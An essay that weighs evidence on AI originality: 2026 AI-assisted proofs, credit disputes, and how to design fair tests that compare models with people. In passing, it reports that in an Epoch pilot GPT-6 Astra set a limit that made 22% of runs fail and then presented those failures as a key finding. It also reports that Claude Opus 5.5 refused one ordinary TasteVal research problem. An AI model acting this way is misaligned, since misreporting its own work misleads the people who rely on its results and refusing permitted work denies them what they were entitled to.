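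The proof is certainly correct. In the 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski had complained that newer models still made logical errors in their proofs, and that the errors had only become harder to spot. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a full set of checks, including one with a second, independently written checking program, and none found an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines.

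Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." His earlier remark that reasoning models had told mathematicians nothing new and profound is no longer true, though.

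### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, one of which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents using an unreleased model found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

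The day before, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, had explained a strategy for such problems that came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If u is the flow and f the outside force, we can write the equation as N(u) = f. Start with a smooth flow u₁ that solves it for some force f₁. Then add a small, rapidly varying correction u₂, chosen so that

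N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0

The step changes the flow noticeably but hardly changes the force that produces it. In a post about the same work, Tao (2026) added that the slowly varying flow amplifies the rapid correction exponentially, so the correction dominates just before the blowup. Repeating the step with faster and faster corrections gives a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had found a variant of this method that worked for several simpler fluid equations. They had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily. Tao thought the variant would probably extend to Navier–Stokes. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, notes that Buckmaster credits the basic programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not to himself, Alpöge or a language model.

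Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. It says it then set its agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others, and that they solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions containing his drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training.

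Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the company says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

Even if OpenAI is right about the drafts, the rumour could have helped. The company learned from it that at least some famous problems were within reach, which was useful to know before committing 10,000 agents. If Buckmaster's suspicion about the drafts were correct, the proof would also be weaker evidence of the model's originality, because some of the ideas would have come from private text. Outsiders can't search that text, and finding no published source for an idea doesn't show that it was absent from the model's training data.

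Author lists don't help to separate human and AI contributions. OpenAI's manuscript names only the company as author. According to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), Anthropic lists Claude as an author of its papers, while the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

On 20 November, again with a great deal of help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that blowup can occur in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu also proved this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts expected. It begins with a computed, approximate flow that repeats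 itself on ever smaller scales. If each repetition takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

### Permanents and determinants

For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both formulas have n! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20. A shortcut computes the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or 8,000 for n = 20, because the minus signs allow us to simplify the matrix first. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

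The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean. Lance Fortnow, who works on similar problems, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

Because two companies proved the same theorem, the result is less likely to have depended on one gifted collaborator or a lucky run. But the companies may not have worked independently, since the Navier–Stokes dispute shows how quickly news of a solution can travel between them.

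### A CRISPR-like system in the DNA databases

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude.

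Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September).

If the Copenhagen team had the finding first and the agents reached it independently, it was new to the agents but not H-creative (new in human history). Its value is also harder to judge than a proof's, because nobody knew in early October what the enzymes do, and finding out requires laboratory work. The case is therefore weaker evidence about originality than the theorems are.

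### New concepts and long combinations

The mathematical results are new and valuable, so they refute the claim that models can't contribute to anything novel. A critic could still say that the models only assembled known methods into very long arguments. That description fits the Navier–Stokes results fairly well, since people had already proposed the strategies. It fits the construction for sums and differences less well, because experts had looked for better examples for half a century.

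The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Tao's initial impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. This suggests that the proof combines known methods on a very large scale. But imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts may be a new idea, and Alpöge describes the ideas that led to it as new.

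The distinction isn't clear for human proofs either. Mathematicians regard Stepanov's argument as a new method, although the polynomials and derivatives it uses, and the fact that a polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, had been known for centuries. André Weil had proved the same result almost thirty years earlier with deep algebraic geometry. Since a theorem can have one proof that uses sophisticated concepts and another that uses mostly elementary ones, we can't tell from the theorem alone whether proving it takes a new concept.

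The length of a proof is also a poor guide. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page incomplete proof that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution by roots, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a proof in six pages. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to well over 10,000 pages. A long first proof may contain a short idea that nobody has yet separated from the rest.

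We could instead count an idea as a new concept if it shortens other work, the same criterion we used earlier for choosing parts. Claude's chains have begun, modestly, to meet this standard, because the same method proves both the original Riemann hypothesis and the generalised one. If number theorists begin to use the chains on quite different problems, we will have little reason to rate them below Stepanov's method. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, distinguishes a theorem's "first proof" from its "right proof", which mathematicians reach only after restating the result and connecting it to others. They may not know which ideas in the Riemann proof matter until they have done that.

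Benson-Tilsen predicted that models wouldn't independently produce many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. One candidate concept from a guided collaboration doesn't refute this. But the proof is strong evidence against the view that models fail whenever a problem differs from textbook examples, which was Demski's experience with category theory in 2025.

### Guidance, attempts and automatic checks

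Tao warns that most evidence about AI in mathematics comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the computing power. OpenAI, for example, set its 10,000 agents to work on every open prize problem and announced a solution to one. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about a century. *Live Science*'s "This is what happened with Claude and me" describes a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that nevertheless led a mathematician to another breakthrough, but other failures may have gone unrecorded.

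Human discoveries have the same bias. Many excellent mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 160 years, but nobody would treat their failures as evidence that someone who eventually proved it lacked creativity. Comparing people with models still requires the success rates of both.

For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts marked the answers of four AI systems that used models available to the public in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This result is better evidence of general ability than any single famous proof, because the problems were new to the systems and the organisers counted the failures. However, the project did not compare the systems with humans,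 and the seven successes combine the best results of all four systems.

The Riemann result is harder to explain as selection after the fact. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says it was once reasonable to ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

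Yudkowsky also thinks the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Mathematics is unusually easy to test, because Lean can reject a faulty argument within minutes or hours, and an agent can then try something else. The same cycle may take months in biology. The 2026 theorems are therefore poor evidence about fields without such quick checks.

A checker can't supply the ideas, however. Finding even a short proof by blind search would take far too long, and the shortened Riemann proof still has 76,000 lines. The models must have proposed promising steps far more often than chance would produce them. Budd and Scarfe's view of AlphaEvolve, that the evaluator supplies the understanding, is hard to maintain here.

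People also chose the questions. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Institute chose the prize problems in 2000. A famous problem has a precise statement, and people already know that an answer would matter. Sometimes choosing the question is most of the difficulty. Mathematicians had lacked a description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an infinite group of symmetries, for over forty years when David Turturean found one in July with GPT-5.6 Pro. David Roe, who had proposed the problem for a benchmark, suggested that the main difficulty was that the answer was likely to be messy. Another mathematician said that the problem had mostly lacked attention.

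In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Buckmaster calls the year's events a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison with chess works for proving a given statement, where success is as clearly defined as in a game. It works less well for deciding what to prove, a kind of research judgement that the theorems of 2026 don't test.

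### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

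Tao, one of the signatories, had explained the danger in August. When people solve a hard problem, they usually develop a technique that other researchers take up and students learn. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress, but a system that optimises only for solutions can produce them without these other benefits. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He added that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting.

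Some theorems are useful before anyone understands them, however. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. The new proof supplies that guarantee even if no human ever reads it. Alpöge also sees the proof as a first step towards understanding. He expects mathematicians to simplify it massively, and wants to help explain it. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). AI can help with some of the work after a solution, as it did when Sernau and colleagues shortened the Lean version.

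People can use AI without giving up on understanding. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, mentions that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output himself.

The medallists' argument also affects how we measure the gap between people and models. A person who proves a hard theorem has usually had to find a new way to think about it, because nobody can know more than a small part of mathematics or try thousands of approaches in a week. A model that can draw on most of the literature and run as thousands of agents might prove the theorem without a new way to think about it. The same proof would then be weaker evidence of concept formation in a model than in a person, which is another example of Benson-Tilsen's missing update.

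Demski could reply that critics are again discounting a success after the fact. To answer him, they would have to make predictions that could fail, for example that number theorists will find no use for Claude's chains of theta lifts beyond the Riemann hypothesis and closely related problems.

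## What a decisive measurement would have to control

If number theorists never use Claude's theta lifts for anything else, that will count against the model's creativity only if both sides agreed beforehand that wider use was a fair sign of creativity. More generally, the measurement needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI-made visual designs, cites Samuel Messick's view that researchers need evidence for each specific interpretation of a score. For example, a runner's 100-metre time is good evidence of sprinting speed but poor evidence of general fitness.

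Some validity problems are easy to find and fix. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot test in which a model sees two works and picks the one that experts preferred. The experts' choice was the first work in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always picked the first work would have scored 95.6%. A clue in the file names was enough to score 91.2%. Shuffling the order within each pair and renaming the files would remove both shortcuts.

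A test without such flaws can still measure the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models matched the communities' broad directions but did far worse at matching their concrete approaches. This is a sensible test of whether a model can tell where a field is heading, but it would be a poor test of originality, because an excellent idea that nobody else would have for twenty years gets a low score.

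Even with a better test, both sides should state in advance how likely they think each result is, so that neither can explain the result away afterwards. Otherwise, if a model did well at inventing concepts, Benson-Tilsen could reply that the concepts were too easy, and if it did badly, Demski could reply that the next model will do better. Suppose Benson-Tilsen gives models a 10% chance of matching people on some test and Demski gives them 70%. A match should then multiply an observer's odds in favour of Demski's view by seven, and a failure should multiply the odds in favour of Benson-Tilsen's by three (90% divided by 30%). If both gave the same probability, the test couldn't help decide between their views, however well designed it was.

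### Checking the definitions first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing the definitions used in claims about AGI. Users grade how suitable a proposed definition is for settling public claims, using five criteria. They also record who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

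The framework is meant to make hidden parameters explicit. The claim "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. These correspond roughly to H, Q and B in the formula for the capability gap.

Aguilera Briones took as a test case the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim held depended on what each kind of definition counts.

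| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Level in a classification of capabilities | Not certified |
| Profile on a battery of psychological tests | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided for lack of evidence |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is too vague to measure | No yes-or-no answer |

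Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might reach different verdicts. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, before models closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Its age matters for the definition based on learning. But the table shows that two people can agree on everything a system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

More evidence may never end such a disagreement. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that some concepts mix description with praise, so competent speakers keep disputing how to apply them. "Creative" seems an even clearer example than "intelligent". Demski's god-of-the-gaps complaint also centres on who may revise a definition, since critics can currently revise "creative" on their own after every AI success.

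### Three claims that need different tests

Not every kind of creativity matters to general AI. A system could write dull poems and still run a laboratory, and skill at listing unrelated nouns might not make it useful there. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with forming new concepts and thinking with them, while Demski's forecast requires only that AI be original enough to speed up AI research. Arguments about the gap often conflate three claims.

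| Claim | What would count against it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: models can't originate concepts | One clear case with nothing to copy | Many proofs by known methods |
| Inefficiency: models originate concepts less efficiently than people | Equal success at equal cost on the same tasks | One triumph after an unknown number of attempts |
| Sufficiency: AI can automate AI research without originating concepts | Automated research that stalls for lack of a new concept | Research that stalls because of careless mistakes |

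Someone can consistently accept both impossibility and sufficiency, because Demski's argument about neglected human ideas doesn't require models to have new ones. Demski's forecast could therefore still be justified even if models were proven to be unoriginal.

### Tests of AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on sufficiency by measuring how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them private. The test-taker, a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so the test-taker's programming skill matters little. The test-taker then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until the run has used 40 hours of computing on one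 H100 (an Nvidia processor for AI) or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison favoured the experts, because a model's figure averages up to six runs per problem, while the human figure comes from the best of about three people.

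Jaffe and Sherburn then had another model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four classes. A solution could follow an existing recipe ("tuned"), combine published components ("composed"), change the structure of a component ("modified") or include a component found nowhere in the literature ("invented"). None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

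Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Evidently nobody needed a new concept to do well on these problems. This supports sufficiency for research of this kind, but it isn't strong support for impossibility, because the results don't show whether models could have invented something if they had needed to.

TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, because its problems come with a fast, reliable score and the test-takers don't choose which problem to work on. On versions of four problems without the score, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts who set the baseline had the score. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Early on, those experts measured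 how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The rate of progress also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the slower growth in quality is a good reason to treat it as one.

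Models do worse on less tidy work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They warn that this doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be harder. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

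Hong and colleagues also found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. That is an obstacle to automating research, but it isn't evidence that the models lack originality, because the difficulty arises after they have produced the idea.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two scored highest on its index of benchmarks.

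Choosing a research question may be a bigger obstacle for AI than answering one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet do the whole job. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, so a model could be superhuman at the part TasteVal tests and still leave much of the work to people.

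### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that succeeds once may fail at a nearly identical task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four variants. One question asks how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when the best of several attempts counted. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related variants, they averaged 85.8%. Most of their errors were in visual perception, so this is evidence about reliability rather than originality.

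If a model has probability p of success on each of k independent attempts, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

If each attempt has a 97% chance of success, at least one success in four attempts is practically certain, but the chance that all four succeed is about 89%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 95%, but there is practically no chance that all 300 succeed.

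The right formula depends on the claim. A single success could refute the claim that a model can't do something, so a test of that claim should look for the best the model can do. An agent that searches for proofs can likewise fail 299 times and still be useful if a program such as Lean recognises the one proof that works. An agent that runs a month-long research project without such a program can't tolerate so many failures, because an early mistake may spoil everything after it. Testers should therefore report both figures for models and for people, since comparing a model's worst result with the best of 24 experts would exaggerate any gap.

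### A possible design

Most of these requirements can be met in a test of inefficiency. Suppose each task is a small simulated world with its own laws, which the organisers write after the models' training cutoff. Players can run experiments in the world. Its behaviour looks complicated until someone defines a quantity that the instructions never mention, much as angular momentum simplifies orbits. To succeed, a player has to describe such a quantity, which guards against a formula that merely fits the data. The player also has to use the quantity to predict 20 new cases, because a description could be fluent but empty.

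Everyone gets the same ten pages of background and takes a short test on them, so the organisers can tell failure to invent from failure to understand. Each attempt may use 200 experiments and $1,000. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour for experts, that pays for about eight hours of a person's work. A model may spend the money on long reasoning or on several agents working in parallel, but the agents share the 200 experiments, submit one answer and count as one attempt. The organisers should also repeat the measurement with a smaller budget to see whether the ranking changes.

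Evaluators should test each model in three harnesses: a minimal one, its developer's own, and one built by an independent team. They should fix all three before anyone else sees the tasks, and publish every result, because the best one alone would partly reflect luck.

Grading is harder to control. In Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, people who know a field judge creative work independently. The graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, so people and models would fill in the same short form. The graders should then guess who wrote each answer. If half the answers come from people and half from models, and the graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the form hasn't hidden who wrote them.

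The organisers also need to measure how much graders disagree. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, experienced AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agreed, but still estimated that researchers would agree with the final labels only 77% of the time. If graders judge new concepts no more reliably than that, each answer needs several graders.

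Every attempt should count, including crashes and refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of TasteVal's eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data. That made little difference to the comparison on the other seven, but counting the refusal as a failure might have mattered more. Either rule is defensible if the organisers choose it before they see the results.

The last step before testing is to register predictions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) shows how specific these can be. In February, a researcher there gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding a complicated interactive web page to his satisfaction by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by late 2027. He also gave it a 5% chance of writing an article that was publishable after two rounds of comments by the end of the year. People who disagree about originality could likewise write down a probability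 for each possible result from the simulated worlds.

### How many attempts it would take

Suppose people succeed in 40% of attempts and models in 25%. We want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference if there is none. The usual approximation for the number of attempts needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

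where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% we chose. This gives n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150. The table shows how much the answer depends on the size of the gap.

| People's success rate (%) | Models' success rate (%) | Attempts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | About 30 |
| 40 | 25 | About 150 |
| 40 | 35 | About 1,470 |

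The formula assumes independent attempts, but five people who try the same task will tend to succeed or fail together if it is unusually easy or hard. If the correlation between two attempts on a task is 0.2, we should multiply the number of attempts by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. That gives 270 attempts on each side, or 54 tasks with five attempts each. This is probably more than necessary, because people and models would face the same tasks and some of the variation in difficulty would cancel out.

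Existing comparisons are often much smaller. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants, and its best model at one point scored 81.9%. Replacing one participant with someone who scored 17 points lower would have reversed the order. TasteVal has many runs but only eight problems, and most of its uncertainty comes from differences between problems, so adding new problems would reduce it more than repeating the existing ones.

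Even 54 tasks couldn't show that success is impossible. If a model failed all 270 attempts and the attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/270, or 1.1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time can still make a discovery when it's practical to run many attempts and a program can check them.

### Which controls are possible now

| Control | Possible now? | Main difficulty |
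|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training data | Yes | Their inventors still borrow from known science |
| The same background material | Yes | It covers only what players read on the day |
| Equal numbers of experiments | Yes | Models can think far longer between them |
| Equal money | Yes | Falling prices soon make the result out of date |
| Several harnesses | Yes | A better one may exist |
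| Blind grading | Partly | Style can reveal the author |
| Counting every attempt | Yes, if outsiders run the test | Companies can practise privately on similar tasks |
| Equal prior knowledge | No | No one can read what a model has read |

Most of these controls are a matter of money and effort. TasteVal's designers spent an average of about 30 hours per problem, so designing 54 tasks would take around 1,600 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Running 270 human attempts would cost $270,000 at $1,000 each, or about $2.5 million at TasteVal's average cost per expert run.

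However much organisers spend, they can't equalise prior knowledge, because no person knows everything the model knows. They can only estimate how much knowledge matters. They could recruit both physicists and lawyers, and include some worlds that resemble known physics and others that don't. If physicists outperformed lawyers only in the familiar worlds, a model's lead in the unfamiliar ones would be harder to attribute to prior knowledge. But this extrapolates from the difference between a physicist and a lawyer to the far larger difference between any person and a model. Someone who thinks that enough knowledge can make up for a lack of originality could reasonably reject the inference.

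### Why one test may not be enough

Once companies know what a test looks like, they can train for it. They don't need the actual tasks, because a model can generate similar ones for practice, as with ARC's puzzles. Outsiders still can't tell how much this practice contributed to the models' success on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI describes the same problem with GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks. Models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

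Training towards a test can be legitimate. People practise too, and if practice in simulated worlds made models better at forming concepts in general, the test would still measure the right thing. To find out, researchers would have to check whether models whose scores rose also did better on quite different tests of originality.

That is the main reason to prefer a family of tests with different weaknesses. Simulated worlds are new but artificial. Experiments that withhold a known idea use real science, but later knowledge leaks in and the models are weak. A third kind of test gives an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that agents still fall short on this kind of work. The questions are real and their answers aren't yet public, but the graders know their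 own answer and may prefer it. A company could train towards any one of these tests, but good results on all of them would be hard to explain by practice or leaks alone.

More tests also give each side more chances to find a result it likes. If each of four independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. So the organisers also need to register a rule for combining the results. For example, people who believe models are less efficient than humans might agree to drop that claim if models matched humans at equal cost on three of the four tests.

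A family of tests would be less conclusive about sufficiency, that is, whether AI can automate AI research without new concepts. The only complete test is to let it try, so anyone who wants to know beforehand has to rely on partial evidence such as TasteVal and Epoch's trials.
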